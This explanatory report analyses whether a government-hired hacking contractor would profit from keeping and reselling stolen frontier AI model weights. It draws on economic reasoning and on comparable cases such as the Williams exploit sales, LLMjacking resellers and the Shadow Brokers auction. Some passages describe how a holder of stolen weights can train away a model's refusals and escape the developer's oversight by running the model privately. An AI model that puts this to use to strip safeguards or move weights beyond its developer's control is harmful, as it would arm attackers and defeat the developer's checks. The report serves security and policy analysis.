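# Incentives for a hacking contractor to keep and resell stolen model weights

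## Model weights, contractors and their state patrons

A hacking contractor is a private company or freelancer that a government pays to break into computer systems. Its state patron is the government agency that hires, protects or tolerates it. Such a contractor might steal the weights of a frontier AI model, which are the learned numbers that make the model work. A frontier model is one at or near the best capability available at the time. The patron would expect to receive the files, but the contractor could first make a copy, and another buyer might pay for it. Whether this second sale would benefit the contractor depends on what buyers would pay, how many of them could run the model, how likely anyone is to trace the sale, and how the patron would react.

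No public source documents a hacking contractor reselling stolen model weights. The evidence comes from economic theory and from comparable trades, such as those in stolen source code and stolen access to AI services, and none of them matches the case exactly.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, wrote to five American AI companies about weight theft at the end of September 2026. Alper reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that Khanna warned that theft by a hostile non-state group could put all of humanity at risk, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. Khanna listed these dangers separately, but a contractor that resells would connect them, because weights stolen for a government would end up with buyers it did not choose.

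### What the files contain

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer's computers compare the model's output with examples and repeatedly make slight adjustments to every weight to improve the output. When training ends, the developer saves the weights in files. Anyone who has those files and suitable software and hardware can run the model.

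The size of the files follows from a simple product:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Mistral (2026), a French AI company, lists its Large 4 model at 1.05 trillion parameters. The files take up about 2.1 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, 1.05 terabytes at one byte, and a little over half a terabyte at half a byte. Using fewer bytes per parameter means coarser rounding, which can reduce quality. Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its parameters, about 5%, for any one piece of text. That reduces the computation but not the size of the files, since the next piece of text may use different parameters.

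*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral released the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in late October. Anyone can download them, so nobody needs to steal them. Developers of closed models, which keep their weights private, mostly do not publish parameter counts, so Large 4 gives only a rough idea of how much data a thief would take. Even a model several times larger would fit on a few ordinary drives.

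Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing leading closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes the weights as the end product of that entire investment. A thief who steals them gets the result without paying to develop it.

### What a thief gains and what stays behind

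A closed model runs on the company's computers, which receive each user's request and send back the answer. The company can therefore refuse a request, keep a log, ban an account or replace the model overnight. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found users whose work with its Claude models could have supported biological weapons development, and that it banned and reported them. Anthropic could do this because it ran the model, but it would receive no requests to inspect from a thief running the same weights on other machines.

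Stolen weights retain some safeguards, because the model has been trained to refuse certain requests. A determined holder can soon remove these safeguards by training the model further on examples of the forbidden behaviour. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could strip them out and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief would lack the legal, commercial and reputational reasons a developer has to deploy its model carefully.

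The developer also cannot get the files back. Writing about open-weight releases, Bengio and colleagues note that a hosting site can remove a model, which stops casual users, but that nobody can recall the copies already made. A stolen copy on a private server is even harder to reach because no hosting site is involved. This also hurts a contractor that sells a copy, because it cannot recall the copy and must accept whatever the buyer does with it.

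Stolen weights do not come with the training data, the training code or the methods the developer used to choose and prepare them. Bengio and colleagues make this distinction when they rank ways of sharing a model. An open-weight release offers only the weights, while a fully open release adds the data and code. Someone who holds only the weights can run and adapt the model but cannot repeat the training that produced it, and so has no direct way to produce its successor. The developer will keep improving its own version, and the stolen copy will not include those improvements.

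A stolen copy often also lacks the serving software, which spreads a large model over many processors and answers many users at once. The parameters and the code are separate files, which may sit on separate systems, so a thief may leave with only the parameters. A buyer would then have to supply the software, along with a lot of expensive hardware. Alper describes model weights as the exact parameters and the code that let a model work, which is too broad a definition for pricing a stolen copy.

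### Between employee and criminal

A hacker on a government's payroll usually works for a salary, under supervision and on the agency's machines, so anything stolen lands on systems the agency controls. An independent criminal has no such supervision and keeps all the proceeds, but has no protector if the police come.

A hacking contractor may have both the opportunity and a motive to resell stolen model weights. It often works on its own equipment, so the stolen files pass through machines that its state patron does not run. Contractors are businesses, and some have sold stolen data to more than one customer. The patron's fee may be far less than the weights would be worth to another buyer. But a contractor that resells them risks losing further contracts and safety from prosecution at home, neither of which an independent criminal has to lose.

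A state that hires a hacking contractor faces what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to act for it but cannot fully see what the agent does. The state can test whether the weights it received work, but it cannot tell from them how many other copies exist.

How much the patron knows about a theft depends on its relationship with the contractor. An agency that ordered the theft knows it happened and can ask questions if the model later turns up elsewhere. An agency that merely tolerates a hacking group may learn of the theft only when the group offers it the files, which the group may already have sold to others. A contracting firm and its employees may also make different decisions about reselling. A firm with years of government work ahead of it has much to lose, while an employee who privately copies the files risks only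 a job and personal punishment.

### What the contractor could do with the weights

After stealing the weights, the contractor has roughly six choices, which differ in how much they earn and how many people learn of the theft.

| Choice | Income beyond the patron's fee | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the weights and delete all other copies | None | Nobody outside the job |
| Deliver the weights and keep a copy | None yet, but a later sale stays possible | Nobody, unless the patron inspects the contractor's machines |
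| Sell a copy | One payment per buyer | The buyer, and any broker (a middleman who buys stolen data and resells it) |
| Sell use of the model | Fees for as long as customers stay | Every customer, though not necessarily where the model came from |
| Demand a ransom | One payment, if the developer gives in | The developer, and probably the police |
| Publish the weights | None directly | Everyone |

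A contractor could pursue these options one after another. It might deliver the weights, keep a copy for some months and then sell it. A contractor that wants money has to leave publication until last, because publication ends exclusivity, the position of being the only holder of a copy or one of very few. A ransom demand has the weakness that the developer would be paying for a promise to delete the weights, and could no more check than the patron could that the contractor had kept that promise. A patron that wanted a secret advantage over a rival state would also soon hear of a ransom demand or publication, and could guess who was responsible.

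Selling use of the model deserves more attention because criminals already run a similar business. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes research by Google's threat intelligence group and the security firm Mandiant on "LLMjacking", in which intruders break into a company's cloud account and run AI models at the company's expense. Some pass the stolen access to resellers. One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. A supplier of Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

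Jet Night's business shows demand for cheap, unofficial use of frontier models, but it is much weaker evidence that a contractor could support itself with stolen weights. Jet Night uses stolen keys, so the victims pay for the computation, whereas a contractor with stolen weights would have to pay for its own hardware. Google's researchers believe that Jet Night can profit at its prices only because the keys are stolen. This suggests that such prices would leave little money for computation, although running a model oneself may cost less than buying access at the official rate. Stolen weights do have the advantage that the victim cannot revoke them, as it can stolen keys. Help Net Security reports several outages at Jet Night that were probably caused by revoked keys.

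Selling a copy to a single buyer involves the fewest people of any way to make money from the weights, and the seller needs no hardware. The incentive for this kind of sale is the one that most needs analysis.

### The public record of weight theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025, but they did not conclude that the weights were safe. Some developers have committed to defending against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Research indicates that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

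About ten months later, Alper wrote that there were only a few known cases of malicious actors allegedly stealing weights, and named none. The two statements are compatible because an alleged theft is not a confirmed one. Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

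In public debate, people sometimes confuse weight theft with training a model on another model's outputs, which is much better documented. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese firms doing this with American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted" from American models. These cases are not weight theft, because the firm needs only access to the original model and produces an imitation without ever obtaining the original's weights.

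The closest recent parallel is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the first break-in affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, a security engineer's summary of the company's bulletins, uses the phrase "incomplete model weights". The published accounts do not establish whose models these were or whether anyone sold them. Because Fireworks mainly serves open-weight models, they were more likely customised versions of public models than a secret frontier model. An incomplete set of weights also will not generally run as the original did.

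As far as anyone has said, the hackers who breached Fireworks were not state contractors. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group with financial motives, and according to David the company linked the activity to a group that sells stolen access to language models. So the one recent intruder known to have reached model weights, or parts of them, is in the business of selling access. This is a single case and the details are unclear, but it does not support the idea that a market in weights already exists.

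The Fireworks case also shows how slowly such facts come out. In its first bulletin the company said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, but it said otherwise about five weeks after discovering the intrusion. A state-backed theft would be harder to discover, and neither the thief nor the patron would have any reason to announce it, so the thin record is weak evidence of how often contractors steal weights or quietly pass them on. It is somewhat better evidence of how often they sell weights openly. Researchers found Jet Night because it was looking for customers, and they would probably also have noticed a widely advertised offer of genuine frontier weights.

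### The argument for resale

With so few cases to go on, the claim that resale pays has to stand as an argument. It has five premises:

1. The contractor can keep a copy without the patron seeing it.
2. Someone other than the patron would pay well for the weights.
3. The contractor can collect that value, although copies cost almost nothing to make.
4. The leak is hard to trace to the contractor.
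5. The expected punishment is smaller than the gain.

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. A few terabytes on the contractor's own machines are simple to copy, and the patron can't tell from the delivered files whether other copies exist. The premise fails if the patron makes the contractor work on the patron's systems, or takes the weights before the contractor can copy them.

Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. A model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop may be worth a great deal to a buyer, but the development cost does not set the price a thief can get. The seller may collect only a small part of the model's value, because the buyer cannot rule out that others have the same files and may have a free open-weight model that does most of the job.

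Premises 4 and 5 also overlap, since the expected punishment is the chance of being caught multiplied by what the contractor would then lose. A contractor whose patron would tolerate the sale could profit from it even if it were easy to trace. If being caught meant prison or worse, even a small chance of it might outweigh a good price. Premise 4 is therefore not necessary, though the argument is much weaker without it.

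## What a buyer would gain from stolen weights

A possible buyer of stolen weights already has other ways to use a capable AI model. It can download an open-weight model for nothing, pay a developer for ordinary access, or buy stolen access at a discount. These are substitutes, and the buyer has no reason to pay for anything they already provide. The most it would pay, its willingness to pay, is:

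willingness to pay = monthly advantage over the best substitute × months the advantage lasts

The monthly advantage is what the buyer gains from the model each month, minus the cost of running it. The advantage lasts from when the buyer gets the model working until a substitute matches it.

A buyer's willingness to pay for stolen weights has little to do with what the developer spent. Sella Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND, bases his case for their high value partly on training costs. He cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A government that would otherwise have trained such a model itself would save that expense and would pay no more than it saved, but a criminal group that was never going to train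 a frontier model would save nothing.

The developer's loss is also a poor measure of a buyer's gain. If someone published the weights, the developer might lose a great deal of business while the thief earned nothing. A spy agency that used a copy quietly might gain a lot without the developer ever noticing a lost sale.

### Banerjee's argument

In the short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that other countries might pay $100 million or more for a stolen frontier model. He also gives three reasons to doubt the weights are worth much: open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind the frontier, a thief could not make money from running a public service, and weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model. Banerjee describes the post as hastily written and does not derive the $100 million, so the figure is a guess. His reasons are more useful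 than the figure, but how much they matter depends on what the buyer wants to do with the model.

Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices if it sold public access to the model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. A buyer would also have to compete with open-weight models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two Chinese ones, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Any company can offer those two models legally.

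Open models can also be very cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of long simulated cyberattacks, each using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are list prices, which include any profit the developer makes, so a thief's own costs could be lower than $85. But a service built on stolen weights would still have to compete with both the legal, better-equipped developer and cheap open models. Banerjee is probably right about this use. His point doesn't apply to a buyer that wants the model for itself, such as an intelligence agency, which doesn't need to undercut anyone.

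The research argument is weaker. Banerjee says that weights reveal little besides the model's architecture, meaning how its layers of calculation fit together. He makes an exception for a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because a thief could question the model about them. One reader of the post objected that current models do not know all the methods used to train them.

Even if stolen weights reveal few training methods, they could still help a buyer's research, because the model itself could write code and run experiments. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model, GPT-8, that makes AI research five times as fast while OpenAI is still keeping it in-house. A country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor. This example is hypothetical, and no one has measured such a benefit from stolen weights. Banerjee also assumes that only countries racing to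 build human-level AI would buy, which suggests there would be few customers.

### Removing safeguards and avoiding oversight

Some buyers would want a model that does not refuse harmful requests. A holder of stolen weights can train the refusals away, but so can a holder of open weights. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its cyber tests of recent open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in which Kimi K3 also helped with software exploits and offensive cyber operations.

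So a buyer would pay little for the absence of safeguards alone, but more for a model without safeguards that is also more capable than the open ones. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the joint evaluation but still trailed the American leaders by a wide margin.

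Many attackers don't need the best model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from a research institute that tracks AI progress, summarises an experiment with GLM 5.3. Using security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, the model built working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal group satisfied with results like these has little reason to spend millions on a stolen model.

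A government planning an operation may not want an American company to see its requests. Running either stolen or open weights on its own machines would keep those requests private. AISI lists private hosting, with no data going back to the provider, among the benefits of open weights. The buyer with a real reason to pay for stolen weights is one that needs both secrecy and abilities that no open model has.

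### How far behind the open models are

For these private uses, the advantage of stolen weights depends on how far the best open models trail the frontier. Researchers usually measure this lag as the number of months since the best closed models reached the level of today's best open model. Epoch and AISI have estimated it, as have the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the discussion forum LessWrong.

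| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
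| Epoch AI | Cyber capability, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |

The four-month average comes from a lenient test. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

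Epoch also says its method may understate the gap, for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The leading closed developers also do not always release their best models, so the comparison omits those models.

The LessWrong analysis supports the same conclusion. It measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached on 17 benchmarks. The delay was nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because outside companies often run the open models in these tests and may run them badly. But the analysis also suggests that the gap on real work is even larger, though it labels this as speculation. Since a buyer wants the model for real work, eight to ten months is probably a better estimate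 of the delay than four for a demanding buyer.

GLM-5.2 trailed further on AISI's main simulated attack than on its short tasks, which test separate skills. The attack has 32 steps across a company network, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the attack result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, but a state hacking unit would presumably care more about long operations than isolated exercises.

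It is hard to say whether the gap is growing. AISI estimated it at six to ten months for most of 2025, so its 2026 result shows the gap narrowing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that Chinese models, which include many of the leading open ones, might fall up to nine months behind as access to advanced chips gets harder. It gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points on a broad index of capability, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Yet PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the same Kimi model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. A buyer that wanted help with that kind of research would have no reason to buy stolen weights.

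All these measurements show how far open models trailed in the past, but a buyer needs to know how long open models will take to match the model on offer. The LessWrong analysis distinguishes these two questions and answers only the first. The answers differ when frontier capabilities jump. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its measured lag does not predict whether future open models will repeat them. A stolen model of that kind might keep its advantage for much longer than the average lag.

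### Discounted access and distillation

A buyer that does not need privacy can get access even more cheaply from underground sellers. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying a *Financial Times* story, reports that Google researchers found such sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. At the full discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account. These discounts may not last, because average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to a SecurityBrief report that also draws on Google's research.

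Stolen access costs far less than stolen weights and the hardware to run them, even at several times $6. The customer can also usually switch to a new model when the developer releases one, while a stolen copy becomes outdated.

Resold access comes with the developer's safeguards, and the developer can still see the requests. The reseller may see them too. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service whose operator can read every customer's prompts. A fraudster might accept that, but an intelligence agency almost certainly would not.

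Buyers with their own training hardware can also train a model on a closed model's outputs, as OpenAI and Anthropic say Chinese firms have done. Google calls this technique distillation and the new model the "student". If the developer publishes the student's weights, distillation also improves the substitutes for stolen weights that are available to everyone else.

Distillation does not copy all abilities equally well. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness on cyber exploits. A plausible reason is that a closed model refuses most requests for offensive work, which leaves few good answers to learn from. If so, distillation is weakest as a substitute for stolen weights in an area where a buyer might gain most from them.

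Developers are trying to stop distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026, and that developers now obscure their models' reasoning, which gives a student model less to learn from. If these measures work, open models will fall further behind and stolen weights will become more valuable. A buyer with stolen weights could also distil from them as much as it liked, since the developer would have no account to block.

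### Unreleased and restricted models

Almost all these substitutes are available only after the developer releases the model. Before then, nobody outside the company can buy discounted access to it or distil from it, and open-weight developers may not even know what it can do. A thief who took the model at that stage would gain a head start equal to the months until release plus the usual lag afterwards.

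This is why Banerjee, despite his doubts, sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model if the model speeds up AI research. A restricted model can be valuable for a similar reason. OpenAI keeps the full cyber version of GPT-6 Astra for selected users, so an ordinary account, stolen or not, doesn't give access to all of the model's cyber abilities. A buyer who wanted them could look for a way around the public version's safeguards, wait for open models to catch up, or buy the weights. If the restricted and public versions share the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, a thief could get those abilities by stealing the weights of either version.

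The premium has limits. An unreleased model may be unfinished, and a buyer has no public version to compare it with, so the buyer may doubt what it is getting. The developer could also release the model soon after the theft. Banerjee expects that if the thief tried to sell the model as a public service, the company would release it and win on price. But a company that withheld a model because it thought the model was dangerous might be reluctant to release it just to hurt a thief's sales.

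### How fast the value fades

Nevo told Rodriguez that whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models arrives depends on how they are used. Newer models matter in competition between countries, though he thought a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. For someone who wants to do "something terrible", he said, it makes no difference that the developer has a better model a few months later.

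The claim about years is hard to reconcile with the measured lag. A country that can download a model four to ten months behind the frontier does not gain years by stealing a frontier model, unless that model has abilities that open developers cannot reproduce. Nevo's point about misuse is stronger, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would stay dangerous however good its successors became. But even if the stolen copy stayed just as dangerous, the buyer would stop paying for it once a free model could do the same job well enough. That may happen before or after the average lag is up.

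A simple example shows how much depends on the timing. Suppose that a contractor steals a model on the day of its release, that the model is worth $5 million a month more to a buyer than the best substitute, and that the sale and setup take 1.5 months. With a four-month lead over open models, the buyer has 2.5 useful months:

$5 million × (4 − 1.5) = $12.5 million

With a ten-month lead it has 8.5 useful months:

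$5 million × (10 − 1.5) = $42.5 million

The longer lead is two and a half times the shorter one, but its value is 3.4 times as high, because the buyer loses the same 1.5 months to setup in both cases. A late theft also removes a larger share of a short lead. If the contractor stole the model with the four-month lead 2.5 months after its release, open models would catch up just as the buyer finished setting it up, and the weights would be worth nothing. If the contractor stole it three months before release instead, the lead would be seven months and the value $27.5 million.

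The $5 million is made up, and a constant benefit is generous, because open models improve gradually and do not catch up all at once. Suppose instead that the advantage starts at $5 million a month on the day of the theft and shrinks steadily to zero over the lead. The formula becomes:

value = ½ × starting monthly advantage × (lead − delay)² ÷ lead

The four-month lead is then worth about $3.9 million and the ten-month lead about $18 million, both less than half their previous values.

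The constant-benefit version also gives a way to judge Banerjee's $100 million. The model would have to be worth $40 million a month to the buyer with a four-month lead, or nearly $12 million a month with a ten-month lead. A government might value a model that highly if it sped up the government's own AI programme or gave its hackers abilities its rivals lacked. A criminal group seems much less likely to do so, because it might be able to buy a month's access to a released model for $6.

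## Prices paid for comparable stolen code and data

The sums in the last example were upper limits, and a seller can expect to receive less. Nobody has published a price for stolen frontier weights, so the closest guide is what people have asked and received for other stolen code and data. An asking price alone is weak evidence because a seller can ask for any amount. The price a buyer agreed to pay and the amount that reached the seller are more useful, but both are known in any detail for only one case.

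### The Peter Williams case

Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight pieces of hacking software from his employer, Trenchant, and sold them to a Russian broker between 2022 and 2025. Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris, makes zero-day exploits, which are code that breaks into devices through software flaws the software's maker does not know about. It sells them only to the US government and close allies. Williams had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, and he became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024, two and a half years after the thefts began.

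The broker, Operation Zero, advertises that it buys exploits and resells them to customers including the Russian government. Williams first contacted it in April 2022. *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day, reports the prosecutors' view that he chose this buyer simply because it paid the highest rates on the open market.

He signed a separate contract for each of the eight items, the first for about $240,000. In December 2023 he agreed to sell another for $2 million, matching a price Operation Zero had advertised three months earlier. A third contract, in June 2025, was for $500,000. The contracts promised him more than $4 million in total. If the total was close to $4 million, the other five items averaged only about $250,000 each, so the $2 million sale was exceptional.

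Operation Zero paid these sums in stages. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* explains that the contracts generally promised a first payment once the buyer had found that the code worked, and further payments if it kept working. An exploit can fail as soon as the software's maker fixes the flaw, so the buyer also wanted updates. In one contract, Williams agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. The $500,000 contract set an initial payment of $300,000 and two later payments of $100,000 each.

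Williams received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. That is a little under a third of the contracts' combined value, and less than the face value of the largest contract alone. He may have received more, since Zero Day notes that the court documents give this amount for upfront payments and do not state a total.

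The best-known figure in the case, a $35 million loss, came from Williams, who told FBI agents that two of the eight tools were worth about that much to Trenchant. The U.S. Department of Justice later described $35 million as the loss he admitted causing, and prosecutors asked the court to make him repay it. Zero Day reported that the court instead ordered him to pay the two companies $10 million, on top of $1.3 million it had already ordered. His known receipts were under 4% of the $35 million and 13% of the $10 million. Both figures concern the owner's loss, and nobody outside Operation Zero knows what it earned from the tools.

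Williams noticed that a broker in South Korea had some of the code he had sold to the Russians, and he still sold the Russians at least one more tool. The court document says only that the South Korean broker "utilized" the code, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). The public documents do not establish that Operation Zero resold it to the broker, though that is the obvious explanation. American officials say Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

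In October 2024, 30 months after Williams first approached the broker, the FBI warned Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its products. Trenchant began an internal inquiry and had Williams oversee it. In February 2025, Williams told a developer by video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. The company later dismissed the developer, who learned from colleagues that it suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He said he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to the Chrome tools. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, reports that he called himself a scapegoat.

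Williams signed the $500,000 contract while the FBI was investigating and delivered the code days before he met its agents. In August 2025 they confronted him with copies of his contracts and receipts for his payments, and he confessed. In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

This case resembles a sale of stolen model weights in some ways but not others. Like stolen weights, a stolen exploit is a copy that leaves the original with its owner, and it loses value over time. But exploits have regular brokers who advertise what they will pay, and buyers need no unusual hardware to use them, whereas stolen weights have neither advantage. Williams also knew the exploits well (he may have written some of the code) and could keep them working, while a contractor that had stolen a model could not produce the developer's next version. The seller of weights does have one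 advantage, because a developer cannot disable a stolen model the way a software maker can disable an exploit.

### The offer of Mistral's internal code

In May 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP offered to sell about 5 gigabytes of internal code stolen from the AI company Mistral, spread over some 450 repositories. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group asked for $25,000, called the price negotiable and promised to sell to only one buyer. It invited Mistral to buy the code and threatened to publish everything for free if nobody paid within a week. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026) reports that the group promised to delete the files if Mistral paid.

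TeamPCP claimed that the code covered the training, fine-tuning and running of models, which would make this the closest case in subject matter. Mistral confirmed the break-in but said that the thieves had reached only non-critical repositories. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* reports that the extract the thieves supplied contained software for managing customers, subscriptions and billing. Nobody has claimed that the files included model weights, and Mistral already gives away the weights of many of its models. The $25,000 is therefore a poor guide to the price of a complete frontier model.

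The terms of the offer are more informative than the price. A promise to sell to only one buyer is worth paying for only if the buyer believes it, and TeamPCP was also threatening to give the files to everyone. The invitation to Mistral suggests that TeamPCP thought the victim might pay more to keep the code from spreading than an outsider would pay to use it.

No buyer has come forward, and it is unclear whether TeamPCP carried out its threat. In mid-September a different account offered Mistral source code for sale on a criminal forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that the company denied any new intrusion. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) noted that at least four of the repository names matched those in the May offer, and that the seller's credibility was in doubt. If the files were genuine, somebody was selling them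 again four months after TeamPCP had promised them to one buyer. They might have come from a customer, from a group member who kept a copy, or from a free release. In any of these cases, anyone who had paid for exclusivity in May would have lost it.

By then Australian police had arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP. *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists Mistral among the group's alleged victims and reports that one of the men is charged with dealing with criminal proceeds worth $100,000 or more. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police also allege both men received cryptocurrency for their roles. Nothing public links that money to Mistral's code. Police believe the group's campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and captured over 500,000 login credentials,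 so the group had plenty of other things to sell.

### What hacking contractors ordinarily earn

A contractor deciding whether to resell stolen weights would compare the likely price with its usual income. The fullest evidence on that income concerns i-Soon, a Chinese company that American prosecutors accuse of hacking for two of China's security ministries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* alleges that i-Soon charged the equivalent of about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, plus an extra fee for analysing the contents. It also alleges that i-Soon had more than 100 employees at times, took in tens of millions of dollars in 2021, and had executives who expected revenue of about $75 million by 2025.

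At i-Soon's top price, a contractor would have to sell about 17 inboxes to earn what Williams is known to have collected, and 167 to earn $12.5 million, the most that the buyer in the earlier example would pay for the weights of a model with a four-month lead.

If i-Soon's revenue in 2021 was only $20 million, the low end of "tens of millions", a $1.3 million sale would add 6.5% to the firm's revenue for one year, and the firm would be risking its other work to get it. A $12.5 million sale would be much harder to turn down.

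Individual hackers may earn far less. Schneier on Security's *Silk Typhoon Hackers Indicted* (2025) quotes a news report about Yin Kecheng, a Chinese hacker whom the United States has charged in a separate case. Yin wrote to a colleague that he wanted to break into a "big target" and hoped to earn enough from it to buy a car. One message is weak evidence about pay in the industry, but a hacker with similar hopes could find a few hundred thousand dollars very tempting, even if his employer would not think it worth the risk.

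Paying hackers well would not remove the temptation. Williams earned more than $775,000 from Trenchant in 2024, and over $2.25 million during the years he was stealing from it. Prosecutors attributed the thefts to a taste for luxury. Williams told the court he was depressed, burnt out and in financial difficulty.

### The Shadow Brokers auction

The most famous attempt to sell stolen hacking tools was an open auction that raised almost nothing. In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers published some tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and offered the highest bidder the password to an encrypted file containing the rest. Bidders had to send bitcoin to a public address, and losing bids would not be refunded. The group also promised to publish more files if the bids reached one million bitcoin, then worth more than $500 million.

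Bidders sent about two bitcoin, or a little over $1,000. The group called off the auction that October, tried other ways of selling the tools, and had published many of them for free by April 2017. One was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A month later, the hackers behind the WannaCry attack used it to lock hundreds of thousands of computers around the world.

The tools were powerful, and the free samples had already shown that the group had real ones. But the terms of sale were terrible. Bidders could lose everything, did not know when the auction would end, and had to bid in public for property stolen from an intelligence agency. Many observers doubted that the group wanted money at all and thought the auction was a political message. The $1,000 is therefore useless as an estimate of what the tools were worth. It is better evidence that buyers who have no reason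 to trust a seller will not bid, even after seeing genuine samples.

| Goods | Price asked or agreed | Known receipts | Main difference from stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams's eight exploit components | More than $4 million agreed | About $1.3 million | Established brokers, and a seller who could supply updates |
| Mistral's internal code | $25,000 asked | None | Miscellaneous code, with no weights reported |
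| i-Soon's hacked inboxes | $10,000–$75,000 each, allegedly | No separate figure; tens of millions of dollars for the whole company in 2021 | Information sold to the contractor's usual government customers |
| NSA tools | Highest bid | A little over $1,000 | Open auction with no refunds |

### Why sellers collect less than the goods are worth

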